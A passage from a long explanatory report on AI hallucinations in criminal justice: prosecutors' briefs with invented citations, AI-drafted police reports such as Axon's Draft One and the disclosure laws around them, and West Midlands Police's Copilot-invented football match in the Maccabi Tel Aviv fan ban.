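| *McGrath*, *Kjoller*, *Mosley* (California) | Madison Maxwell | Jesse Wilson | Taken off her cases; later resigned; inquiry pending |
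| *Payne* (Georgia) | Deborah Leslie | Tasha Mosley | Suspended by the court and by her employer |
| Kenosha County case (Wisconsin) | Attributed to Xavier Solis | Xavier Solis | Sanctioned; filing thrown out |
| *Daghra* (federal, Michigan) | Not identified | Todd Blanche | No sanction |
| *Fivehouse* (federal, North Carolina) | Rudy Renfer | W. Ellis Boyle | Lost his job; reprimanded |

Judges can use the same penalties against prosecutors as against private lawyers, but if a judge fines a district attorney's office, taxpayers pay. Suspending the prosecutor who wrote a brief or requiring outside checks of the office's briefs would put more pressure on the people responsible.

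The Georgia justices disagreed about whether responsibility extended beyond Leslie. Two of them objected to admonishing Mosley, the district attorney, because she has to be able to trust her staff and had already apologised and disciplined Leslie. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, not Mosley personally, because Leslie filed the briefs on the office's behalf. The question did not arise in Wisconsin, where the judge sanctioned the district attorney himself for a response that cited false authorities and did not disclose the use of AI, according to Newser's *Judge Blasts DA Over AI 'Hallucinations' in Filing* (2026).

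Employers can act faster than courts. Mosley suspended Leslie and filed a complaint with the state bar within weeks of the hearing, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026). But a prosecutor who leaves one office can still find work in another. Maxwell resigned in May 2026 and now works for the district attorney in nearby Sutter County, CalMatters reports.

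Only licensing bodies can bar a lawyer from practising throughout a state. Justice Department cases reach them slowly because the department's ethics office first investigates and passes its findings to a review unit, which can then make recommendations to a state bar. The ethics office publishes *Investigative Summaries* only as far as privacy law and department policy allow, so a defendant may never learn that it investigated the lawyer in their case.

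Voters can remove most local chief prosecutors, but not the deputies who write the briefs or the US attorneys, whom the president appoints. Voters also depend on what the office tells them, and Wilson wrongly said in a local newspaper that his office had promptly corrected the errors.

### What immunity covers

A defendant normally cannot sue a prosecutor for damages over a false brief. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), a man who had been freed after a murder conviction sued the prosecutor, accusing him of knowingly using false testimony. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors have absolute immunity for starting a prosecution and presenting the government's case. It feared that prosecutors would otherwise make decisions to protect themselves from lawsuits by the people they charged. Filing a brief is part of presenting a case, so the immunity would probably apply even if the prosecutor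 knew a citation was false.

Absolute immunity also protects many supervisors. In *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009), the Supreme Court extended it to chief prosecutors accused of failing to train and supervise their staff in disclosing information about informants. A failure to train prosecutors to check AI output looks similar, because it too concerns how they conduct a case. Prosecutors get weaker protection when they investigate crimes or talk to the press, but a misleading newspaper article rarely violates a defendant's constitutional rights.

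Prosecutors' immunity blocks only claims for damages. Courts can still sanction prosecutors, bars can discipline them, and the Supreme Court noted in *Imbler* that criminal law applies to them too. Discipline matters more for prosecutors than for private lawyers, whose clients can also sue for malpractice.

### What a defendant can ask for

While a case is open, the defendant can ask the judge to disregard the false brief, order an explanation and make the prosecution pay for the work of exposing it. Kjoller's lawyers asked for compensation and an investigation. Getting the whole prosecutor's office removed from the case is much harder, because California law requires a conflict of interest that makes a fair trial unlikely. Careless citations alone would probably not meet that test.

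After a judge rules, the defendant can appeal or ask for the ruling to be vacated, as in Payne's case. The new decision may be no better for the defendant, because real cases may support the same result as the invented one.

Overturning a conviction is harder still. Jurors do not read legal briefs, and an appeals court can look up the law itself. A defendant would therefore usually have to show that the false authority led to a wrong ruling and that the ruling affected the verdict. Leslie's AI-drafted filings all came after Payne's trial, so they cannot have influenced the jury.

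None of these cases shows that a conviction or detention rested on invented authority. A judge ordered Kjoller held without bail in April 2025, more than four months before Maxwell's brief, although the headline of *Prosecutor Used Flawed A.I. to Keep a Man in Jail* (2025) suggests that flawed AI kept him there. Despite the brief, the appeal court later found his detention unlawful. The hold on Daghra's bond also began automatically, not because of *Taylor v. Hott*. Payne's case comes closest, because a judge relied on false citations in refusing to reopen her conviction.

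Such a case could still exist without anyone knowing. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and defendants who plead guilty often give up most grounds for appeal. If the judge in Turner's case had believed the invented quotations and admitted the evidence, Turner might have pleaded guilty, and nobody would have had much reason to read Vogt's brief again.

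## 2024–2026: police reports drafted by AI

Most criminal cases start with a police officer's written account. Since spring 2024, American officers have been able to use AI to draft that account. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells the best-known tool, Draft One. Competing products include Truleo and Code Four. Hundreds of US departments use Draft One, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). San Diego's police asked vendors for information about such tools in July 2026, according to *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026). On December 2, the British newspaper The Independent called AI police reports "a growing concern as use by departments expands".

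The typical error in these reports is an invented fact, which is harder to check than a fabricated authority.

### From recording to signed report

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how Axon's Draft One works. After an incident, software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest. Axon's software sends all this, with instructions written by Axon, to a language model, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4. The model returns a narrative that covers, in a standard order, the date, time and officer, the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the grounds for suspicion.

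A white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) points out that speech recognition can mistranscribe unclear audio or insert words nobody said, and that the language model that drafts the report can then add more fabrications.

The model also works only from audio, so it can't include a limp or a smell of alcohol unless somebody mentions it aloud or the officer adds it later. Officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, therefore learned to describe their actions and observations on camera. This makes the draft more complete, but it also adds the officer's interpretation. If an officer shouts that a man is reaching for a gun, the draft will probably include that, even if he wasn't.

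The officer must then turn the draft into a report. Adams and colleagues list the features that Axon says encourage careful reading. The draft has gaps the officer must fill and deliberate errors the officer must correct, and a department can set how much of the text officers must write themselves. Before submitting the report, the officer acknowledges that AI generated it and swears that it is accurate. In Aurora, Colorado, officers usually copy the draft into Word, revise it there and transfer the result to the police records system, a spokesman told Westword. Departments commonly require a supervisor's approval as well.

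The deliberate errors show whether an officer has read the draft, but not whether the officer has compared it with the recording. In the acknowledgement on a Draft One report, an officer in Gilbert, Arizona, confirmed that the report accurately reflected the officer's recollection. But the text came from a recording, and an officer may read it before trying to remember what happened.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Draft One saved neither the draft it generated nor any edited version. Once the officer pasted the text into the report, the original disappeared. The recording and the final report remained, but without the draft nobody could later tell which sentences came from the AI and which from the officer.

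An Axon executive defended not saving Draft One's original drafts by comparing the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon with the officer's edits. EFF has the better argument, because a discarded AI draft could show that a false statement in the report began with the software, whereas an officer's discarded wording shows only how the officer's phrasing changed.

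### What the report decides later

Ferguson (2025) writes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports are often the only official record of an incident. They influence whether a judge finds probable cause (enough reason to believe the person committed a crime), whether the defendant waits for trial in jail, whether the court excludes evidence, and what plea bargain the prosecutor offers.

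At a first hearing, a judge may have little besides the officer's account. Prosecutors also rely on it when choosing charges, and a false detail such as a threat or a reach for a weapon can turn a minor charge into a serious one. Most cases end in guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve them, Fradella and White note, and nobody may ever compare it with the footage.

If there is a trial, the officer may have to testify a year later. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer who led the Manchester study, says that people remember a report they wrote better than one they reviewed. Friends sometimes ask him about incidents from his police career that he has forgotten because he wrote nothing about them.

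Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says in the same episode that one of the worst outcomes would be an officer testifying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it". Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors have the same fear.

An officer who says this at least alerts the court. It may be worse if the officer rereads the AI's mistake before the trial, takes it for a memory and testifies to it with confidence. The ACLU's view that this contamination of memory is impossible to solve even in theory seems too strong. Adams suggests that officers first write notes or dictate what they remember, then have the AI organize the material, and finally edit every sentence. If the department kept the notes, a court would have a record of what the officer remembered before seeing the AI's draft.

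### A frog and a threat

In January 2026 news spread of an AI-drafted police report from Heber City, Utah, which stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background, and the software had included it in the narrative. Sergeant Rick Keel told FOX 13 that this was when the department learned "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), the local station attributed the text to Draft One, which Heber City was testing alongside Code Four. The department kept using AI and added more review.

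SmarterArticles calls this the safest kind of error, because no supervisor would approve it. An officer could easily overlook a smaller one. The article's example is whether a suspect reached *toward* his waistband or *into* it, a difference that could help justify a search or even a shooting.

In an Australian test, officers ran Draft One on a past case involving a person with a hidden firearm. Draft One wrote that the person had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The false claim didn't look odd because a reader would expect a threat in a case about a hidden gun. An officer found the error by reviewing the footage. ABC News in Australia reported the error in October 2026, and Fradella and White also describe it.

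General chatbots carry a further risk because they may have no recording of the incident to work from. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion in a lawsuit over immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote, Ellis described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a use-of-force report from a short description and several images. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate.

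The program had so little input that it had to supply most of the details itself, much as Deloitte's software did when staff told it to complete the footnotes. But Ellis did not trace any particular false statement to ChatGPT, and had plenty of footage that contradicted the agents.

### Two hearings in Arizona

In two rulings in Maricopa County, Arizona, the use of AI affected a court's decision even though nobody had proved that a report was false. On October 29, 2026, a state trooper stopped a man for allegedly driving through Phoenix at more than 100 miles per hour. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported a smell of alcohol, several open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a note that it had been generated with the help of Truleo, an AI tool.

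Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel ordered the man's release at his first hearing. Fenzel could not tell whether AI had written the allegations in whole or in part, so he could not decide whether there was probable cause. Prosecutors remained free to continue the case. The man missed his next court date, as Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*.

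The state police told ABC News that troopers must compare an AI draft with the footage and other evidence, verify times, names, locations and actions, and get a supervisor's review. The note at the end of the report mentioned none of these steps. It described the facts as the officer's own observations but did not explain how the software got them. The trooper might have dictated them or only approved what the AI wrote.

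Still, the decision is hard to reconcile with how courts treat lawyers. Since *Mata*, judges have held that a signer is responsible for a document no matter who or what drafted it. By that reasoning, an officer who adopts a report adopts its allegations as their own. Fenzel's caution is easier to understand at a first hearing, where the defence has had little chance to check anything. But releasing a suspect because of an honest disclosure gives officers a reason not to disclose.

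Fenzel took a milder approach in the second case. On November 12, police in Gilbert arrested a woman who, relatives said, had held a knife in front of someone's face during a family dispute. The officer disclosed using Draft One. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony assault charge but accepted two lesser charges. He gave the evidence limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed.

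The felony allegation failed mainly because the report recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim, which left too little to show that she reasonably feared immediate injury. The AI may have left something out, but nobody has shown that it did.

| Case | Was there a false statement? | Effect on a charge or arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Heber City, Utah | Yes, an officer became a frog | None reported |
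| Australian test | Yes, the draft included threats that the woman had denied | None; officers were testing the tool on a past case |
| Immigration agents, Chicago | The judge found reports inaccurate but did not establish that AI was the cause | None reported; it weakened the agents' credibility in a lawsuit |
| Drunk-driving arrest, Arizona | None shown | Suspect released; prosecutors may continue |
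| Knife allegation, Arizona | None shown | Felony charge failed, mainly for lack of evidence |

### An alleged fabrication in Derbyshire

The English case differs because it concerns alleged deceit. In June 2026, a Derbyshire Constabulary officer was under criminal investigation over claims that they had used AI to fabricate evidence. The BBC reported that it was thought to be the first such case in Britain, according to *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026).

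The alleged offence is perverting the course of justice, which Sharp reserved for the most serious cases of false material in court. It requires intent, so an officer who merely missed a hallucination would not be guilty of it. The investigation was still open in June, and the claims remain allegations.

### Does the tool save time?

Axon has advertised Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that this figure came from officers' own estimates. TechBriefly reports the department's estimate as nearly 70%.

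In 2024 Adams and colleagues tested whether Draft One saved officers time, in a randomised trial in Manchester whose method they had registered in advance. They assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. The two groups took about the same time. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no time saving.

Reports in Manchester had previously taken an average of 55 minutes, so an 82% cut would have saved about 45 minutes each. The trial was large enough to detect a saving of about ten minutes if the reports were independent observations. They were not fully independent because each officer wrote several, so the researchers could have missed a saving of ten minutes or slightly more, but not one of 45. Adams says in the RTI podcast that about half the officers who used the tool nevertheless believed it had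 saved them time.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because it did not save as much time as they had hoped, Alaska Public Media (2024) reports. A deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had cut into the savings, according to EFF. A study of a different AI tool found that it added 18.5 minutes per incident.

These results do not show how fast the tools are now, because the Manchester officers had only just learned to use Draft One, and it ran on GPT-4, which is long out of date. But even with a better model, a careful officer has to watch the same recording. A department that reports very large time savings may have a better tool, or its officers may be checking less. Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

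### Are the reports accurate?

Adams et al. later tested the quality of the reports in a 2026 study. They gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 senior officers, who had approved reports for an average of nearly 22 years. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports came from Draft One. The officers did not know which ones, and their guesses were no better than a coin flip.

The AI-assisted reports had harder vocabulary and were less readable. Reviewers gave them about the same overall rating as the others but a lower one for accuracy, equivalent to moving a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.038). The estimates for all six measured qualities also leaned against AI. If each were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, the chance of all six pointing in the same direction would be

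$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 3.1\%$$

That evidence is weaker than it looks. A reviewer's ratings of the same report are unlikely to be independent. Testing six qualities also makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which the accuracy result would not meet. The study also measured how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how well they matched the recordings.

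The approval rates are more worrying. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, yet they would have approved only about 22% of reports on first reading, with or without AI. The ACLU concludes that AI's polished style did not fool experienced managers. But sensing that a report is less accurate does not protect the defendant if the manager still approves it.

A better test would compare random samples of AI-drafted and officer-written reports with the footage and count the false statements in each. Police are adopting such tools before anyone has run this test. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) mentions two US departments that routinely used a system for analysing body-camera audio without having its accuracy assessed.

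### Prosecutors disagree

Prosecutors have to defend AI-written police reports in court but often have no say in whether police buy the software. Quinn says that some prosecutors refuse cases with these reports, while others ask only for disclosure.

In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives drafted with AI. Daniel Clark, the chief deputy prosecutor, wrote that the office did not fear new technology but had "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now", according to Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*. Such a ban depends on officers' honesty, because experienced supervisors cannot tell AI-assisted reports from other reports.

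Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, has taken a less strict position. In September 2026, its prosecutor urged police to be cautious, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

On November 10, 2026, twelve days after the drunk-driving arrest, Tom Van Dorn, who handles police relations for Maricopa County's prosecutors, emailed agencies a suggested statement disclosing the use of AI in reports. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) first reported the email. Van Dorn admitted that prosecutors did not yet know exactly what judges wanted. The Phoenix Focal quoted the suggested statement, in which the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

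The suggested wording does not describe Draft One, which selects facts from a transcript and writes the narrative, though it might be accurate for a report that an officer typed in full and had a chatbot tidy up. An officer who pasted it into a Draft One report could be adding a false statement. The wording also would not have answered Fenzel's question about how much the AI had contributed, since every report would carry the same sentence.

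### California and Utah

California and Utah have made disclosure a legal duty. California's law, SB 524, has applied since January 1, 2026. Utah passed SB 180 in 2025. California requires considerably more:

| Duty | California (SB 524) | Utah (SB 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Each agency must have one that requires the disclosure and signature below | Agencies must have a policy on generative AI |
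| Disclosure | The report must name the AI program and prominently state that AI wrote it fully or in part | The report must state that it contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies that they reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it for as long as the official report | No such duty |
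| Audit trail | The agency records who used the AI and which footage it drew on, for the same period | No such duty |

SB 524 also restricts vendors from sharing, selling or otherwise using the information that police give them for processing. The law does not treat a draft as the officer's own statement. Otherwise, a defence lawyer could accuse an officer who corrected the software's mistakes of changing their story.

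In both states the officer must vouch for the report, as officers already did before AI. This requirement may remind officers to read the report, which is enough to catch an obvious error like the frog. To catch the error in the Australian draft, an officer would have had to compare it with the recording, and a signature doesn't show whether an officer has done that.

California requires police to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer who obtains it can compare it with the final report and see what the officer changed. If an invented threat appears in both, it probably came from the AI and the officer missed it. If it appears only in the final report, the officer added it. The lawyer can then use the audit trail to find the relevant recording. An officer who changes nothing in a long draft may still have checked it carefully, but will have to answer questions about it.

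A stored draft would also have given Fenzel some of the information he lacked. Courts may not have time to compare versions at a first hearing, but a prosecutor could compare them beforehand and tell the judge what the AI contributed. In California, this is possible only if a police department's software lets it save the draft, which Draft One did not do when EFF examined it in 2025.

### Who answers for the report?

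Police departments defend the tools by pointing to staff shortages and saying that officers remain responsible for their reports. East Palo Alto had eight vacancies out of 36 sworn positions when its chief, Jeff Liu, told KQED that faster reports would be a win, provided they were no less accurate. In Boulder, Colorado, a police spokeswoman told Westword that every report remains "100 percent the responsibility" of its author. Axon's Smith has advised police not to use the tool for shootings by officers because the events are so complex and the stakes so high, according to Slashdot's *Taser Company Axon Is Selling AI*.

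The civil liberties groups doubt that an officer's review is enough. The ACLU warns that AI may slant a narrative too subtly for an officer to notice, even when it makes no clear mistake. Automation bias makes officers more likely to miss the slant. Quinn, who does not oppose the tools, expects officers to check carefully at first and then grow complacent.

Writing a report is also a check on the officer. Quinn says it forces investigators to ask what they know and how they know it. An officer who has to explain a search in their own words may realise that the grounds were weak. They may never realise this if AI has already drafted a fluent explanation.

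Police can fairly answer that officers also forget, exaggerate and sometimes lie. In Adams's study, reports written without AI were no more likely to satisfy the reviewers. These are good reasons to compare AI-drafted reports with ordinary police reports instead of perfect ones. But a draft based on a recording might include something an officer would rather leave out, which strengthens the case for keeping the draft so that deletions are visible.

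In practice, the officer's responsibility is less than "100 percent." Perjury generally requires knowing that a sworn statement was false, so it would rarely cover an officer who overlooked an AI's mistake. Courts sanction careless lawyers directly, but an officer who is not a party to the case mainly risks a hostile cross-examination or discipline by the department. That department may have bought the software to save time.

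## 2025–2026: the invented football match in a police intelligence report

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, wrote that the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in Britain on November 9, 2023, against West Ham United. No such match took place. An employee had got the claim from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. It was easy to disprove with a list of results.

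The match appeared in a report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which was considering whether Maccabi's fans could safely attend a game at Aston Villa on November 6. The group includes the council, the police and other organisations, and its advice is not binding. Formal responsibility lay with the council, which issues the ground's safety certificate. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that in practice the police were the main driver of the decision to keep the fans out. The council's leader agreed with that finding in Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026).

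### From a search to a report

British police run large events through three levels of command. Gold commanders set the strategy, silver commanders set the tactics, and bronze commanders run the work on the ground. Craig Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, wrote to MPs that the force's intelligence manager had used Copilot on September 5 to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK. The manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, who noted it in his plan.

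Football officers normally look up earlier matches in a national police database, which had nothing on Maccabi in Britain. Mark Roberts, who leads football policing nationally, explained in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the club had played there but nobody had recorded any incidents. The lack of recorded incidents was itself useful for a risk assessment. Copilot instead supplied an invented match, with an opponent, a competition and a date.

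The dates below come mainly from Guildford's letter, the MPs' report and *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 5, 2025 | The intelligence manager runs the Copilot search |
| September 17 | The manager briefs the result to the first gold meeting; the force still plans to admit away fans |
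| October 1 | A chief inspector speaks to Dutch police about Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam |
| October 7 | The advisory group meets for the first time about the match |
| October 10 | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| October 16 | The group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets |
| October 24 | The group meets again, with a written police report that includes the West Ham match |
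| November 6 | Aston Villa play Maccabi without away fans |
| December 1 | Guildford denies to MPs that the match came from an AI search |
| January 6, 2026 | Guildford and an assistant chief constable tell MPs that the force did not use AI |
| January 12 | Guildford admits in a letter that the match came from Copilot |
| January 14 | Cooke's letter appears; the home secretary says she has no confidence in Guildford |
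| By January 19 | Guildford has retired |

### Two denials and an admission

At the first hearing, Guildford conceded that the West Ham match was wrong but attributed the error to "social media scraping". The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows that he answered "No, not at all" when an MP suggested it came from an AI search. He added that the error had "no material impact" on a document of eight or nine pages.

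Five weeks later Guildford brought a note on the subject and told MPs, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the database and had "basically googled" the answer. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether he meant Google's AI function. Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search, then said that the force had not "routinely" used AI. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who had taken over as gold commander on October 17, said, "AI was not used."

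The Home Affairs Committee found that somebody inside the force had already disclosed the use of Copilot by then, but nobody had told Guildford. He had given the inspectors the same denial, while another person they interviewed told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford learned of the Copilot use on January 9 and wrote to the MPs three days later. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reports that he offered a "profound apology" and said his belief in the Google explanation was "honestly held". Parliament released the letter on January 14, according to UK Parliament's *Football Policing* (2025).

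Guildford later wrote that a football officer had also run a Google search, so the Google explanation was partly true. The MPs accepted that he had not misled them on purpose but accused him of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". That seems fair. No chief constable can know about every search in a large force, but an MP had asked him directly about AI, and he had five weeks to find out who had produced the match and how. His position was much like that of a lawyer who signs a junior's explanation without checking it.

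The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons on January 14 that she did not have confidence in Guildford and that a statutory process would govern any further action, according to Hansard's *West Midlands Police* (2026). In a letter the same day, Cooke criticised the force's intelligence, record keeping, communications and dealings with local Jewish people. The false match and the denials alone therefore cannot explain Guildford's departure.

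### Did the match lead to the ban?

The invented West Ham match probably made little difference to the decision on Maccabi's fans. The silver commander had the claim from September 5, and the force kept planning to admit the fans for nearly four more weeks. Roberts called the conversation with the Dutch police the "tipping point", and Guildford agreed. The advisory group gave its advice on October 16, and Cooke found no sign that anyone had mentioned the match to the group before the written report the following week.

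The early date also clears the police, at least for this error, of the more serious suspicion that they had scraped around for reasons to justify a ban. When Bradley told the officers it looked that way, O'Hara replied that the search dated from when they still expected the fans to come. He was wrong about AI in the same answer, but Guildford's dates support him on the timing.

The claims about Amsterdam had much more influence. In November 2024 there had been serious disorder there around Maccabi's match against the Dutch club Ajax. Cooke compared what West Midlands Police wrote about it with the official Dutch reports and with what the Dutch commanders told his inspectors:

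| Police claim | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers deployed over several days | The Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans linked to the Israeli army | Several sources run together and wrongly stated as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeting Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| Fans throwing members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
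| Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and attacks on other vehicles |
| Several officers injured | One officer with hearing loss |

Some Maccabi fans did attack taxis, pull down a Palestinian flag and sing racist songs. The Dutch police confirmed to MPs that they had said they would never want the club in Amsterdam again, though they were referring to the violence on both sides. The intelligence report exaggerated a real problem, and its account of the river incident reversed who had attacked whom.

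### Where the official accounts differ

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the MPs wrote that confidential evidence indicated that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. They concluded that some of this material was already in the gold commander's October 10 letter, which said that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities.

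If the MPs are right, false output from an AI system reached the group's chair six days before the group advised against admitting the fans. Their finding does not contradict Cooke's, because he called his views preliminary and did not rule out further uses of AI. But the MPs did not say which claims came from Copilot, and readers cannot check evidence that remains confidential.

The police had given a different origin for most of these claims. In December Guildford said the claims about attacks on taxi drivers, people in the river and the targeting of Muslims came from what Dutch commanders had told his chief inspector. The Dutch police dispute that. Both origins could be partly right, since an officer who had misunderstood a conversation might have found the same mistake in an AI answer and taken it as confirmation.

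At least one wrong number seems not to have come from AI. The October 10 letter gave the Dutch deployment as 2,000 officers, but the report two weeks later gave it as 5,000. Guildford called the higher figure a "professional assumption" by the silver commander about the whole operation. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but for a match in Paris. John Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, who had investigated the events in Amsterdam, gave MPs an explanation for the crowd of 500 to 600 that also didn't involve AI. He thought somebody had added a group of 50 to 70 troublemakers to some 400 fans in a casino. A hostile group had been waiting outside to ambush those fans, so the total would have counted intended victims as attackers.

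The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, gives yet another account of the sequence. When it announced its investigation in January, the IOPC (2026) said that "the briefings and intelligence report" had together underpinned the ban. In an update on August 26, the IOPC (2026) said this only of the October 24 briefing, which was presented too late to have caused the advice given on October 16.

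The invented match could have helped to keep the ban in place. After the prime minister and others criticised the first decision, the chair said the group would rely on the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The IOPC's wording fits that second decision. A different report still might not have brought any fans to Birmingham. O'Hara told MPs that at some point it became clear that Maccabi would not accept away tickets.

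### How much the false claims mattered

The police had good reasons to worry apart from Amsterdam. In early September they received intelligence, which they rated reliable, that some local people intended to "arm themselves" against Maccabi's fans. A visit by Legia Warsaw's supporters in 2023 had ended in about 50 arrests and injuries to officers. Large protests were likely no matter who attended.

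Police might have been able to manage these dangers without a ban. Mann had proposed searching the fans elsewhere and bringing them in by coach under police escort, as English forces do for hostile fixtures. Roberts recalled that police had once sent Glasgow Rangers supporters to Wigan first and handed out tickets only on the coaches to Manchester. When Bradley put this option to O'Hara, O'Hara replied, "That could be managed." But he objected that Maccabi's fans might attack the local community, and cited what the force had heard about Amsterdam.

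By O'Hara's own reasoning, the exaggerated claims made the usual precautions look inadequate. Cooke likewise wrote that the force had pressed its case so strongly that the group had "little or no option" but to accept it. The false claims about Amsterdam therefore probably contributed to the ban. It is impossible to say how much of that contribution came from Copilot without knowing what the Dutch commanders said on October 1.

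The MPs also could not rule out political influence. Two councillors on the group had campaigned against the match, and one of them failed to declare this at the first meeting.

### Confirmation bias

Cooke and the MPs both blamed confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for and believe evidence that fits what they already think. It differs from automation bias, which makes people trust a machine whatever its answer. An officer with confirmation bias might accept a Copilot answer that Maccabi's fans were dangerous but reject one that they were harmless.

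Cooke found that the force had reviewed official Dutch reports during its planning. Those reports correctly described the Maccabi supporter in the canal and the single injured officer, so no AI error can explain why the force preferred a worse version.

The direction of the errors points to the same conclusion. Of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed from the October 24 report, seven made the fans or the disorder look worse. The exception was the West Ham match, since the passage Cooke quotes about it accuses nobody of wrongdoing. Cooke chose these as examples, so they may not be typical of the whole report. Copilot could also have introduced some of the slant if someone asked it a question that assumed the fans were violent, since language models tend to produce answers that fit their users' assumptions.

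Biased checking can produce a slanted report even from an unslanted source. In a hypothetical example, a draft contains 20 errors, ten that make the fans look worse than they are and ten that make them look better. Officers who expect trouble catch eight of the errors that favour the fans, because those surprise them, but only two of the errors against them. The final report then has eight errors against the fans and two in their favour. A more accurate AI tool would therefore have reduced the number of errors without making the report balanced.

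The force also heard from too few people who might have challenged its view. It consulted a national Jewish security charity, the Community Security Trust, whose representative warned that he did not speak for local Jews and that a ban would feel like an attack on them. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Neither Cooke nor the MPs found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the decision, but the MPs concluded that the failure to consult local Jews earlier gave people a reason to suspect it.

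### The checks that failed

Police distinguish between information, which can be anything from a web page to a rumour, and intelligence, which somebody has assessed and tried to corroborate. According to Cooke, some of the material in the October 24 report had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. This explains how unsupported claims about Amsterdam could get into the report. It explains the inclusion of the West Ham match less fully, because an intelligence manager had supplied it. Colleagues may have assumed that a fixture from such a source had already been checked.

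Over the next seven weeks, the reference to the match went from an email to the silver commander's plan, then to a gold meeting and finally to a report that the force's "most senior level" approved. Anyone who believed the match had happened had an obvious reason to call London's Metropolitan Police, which would have known how Maccabi's fans behaved there. Guildford said the force had not done so because the item was "irrelevant", but if it was irrelevant, nobody needed to include it.

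The use of Copilot was a separate failure. The MPs wrote that evidence from the force suggested the use was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to Guildford and O'Hara. Readers who know that a claim came from a chatbot have a reason to check it, but a ban can deprive them of that reason if employees keep using the tool and don't say where they got their answer.

The third problem was that the chief inspector did not keep his handwritten notes of the October 1 call, which nobody had recorded. He briefed his commanders orally within a day, but he turned the notes into an email on October 9, the same day the advisory group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans. The original notes could have shown whether the email matched what he wrote during the call, and helped to separate the Dutch commanders' claims from Copilot's output.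 Much as with Draft One's discarded drafts, only a later version remained.

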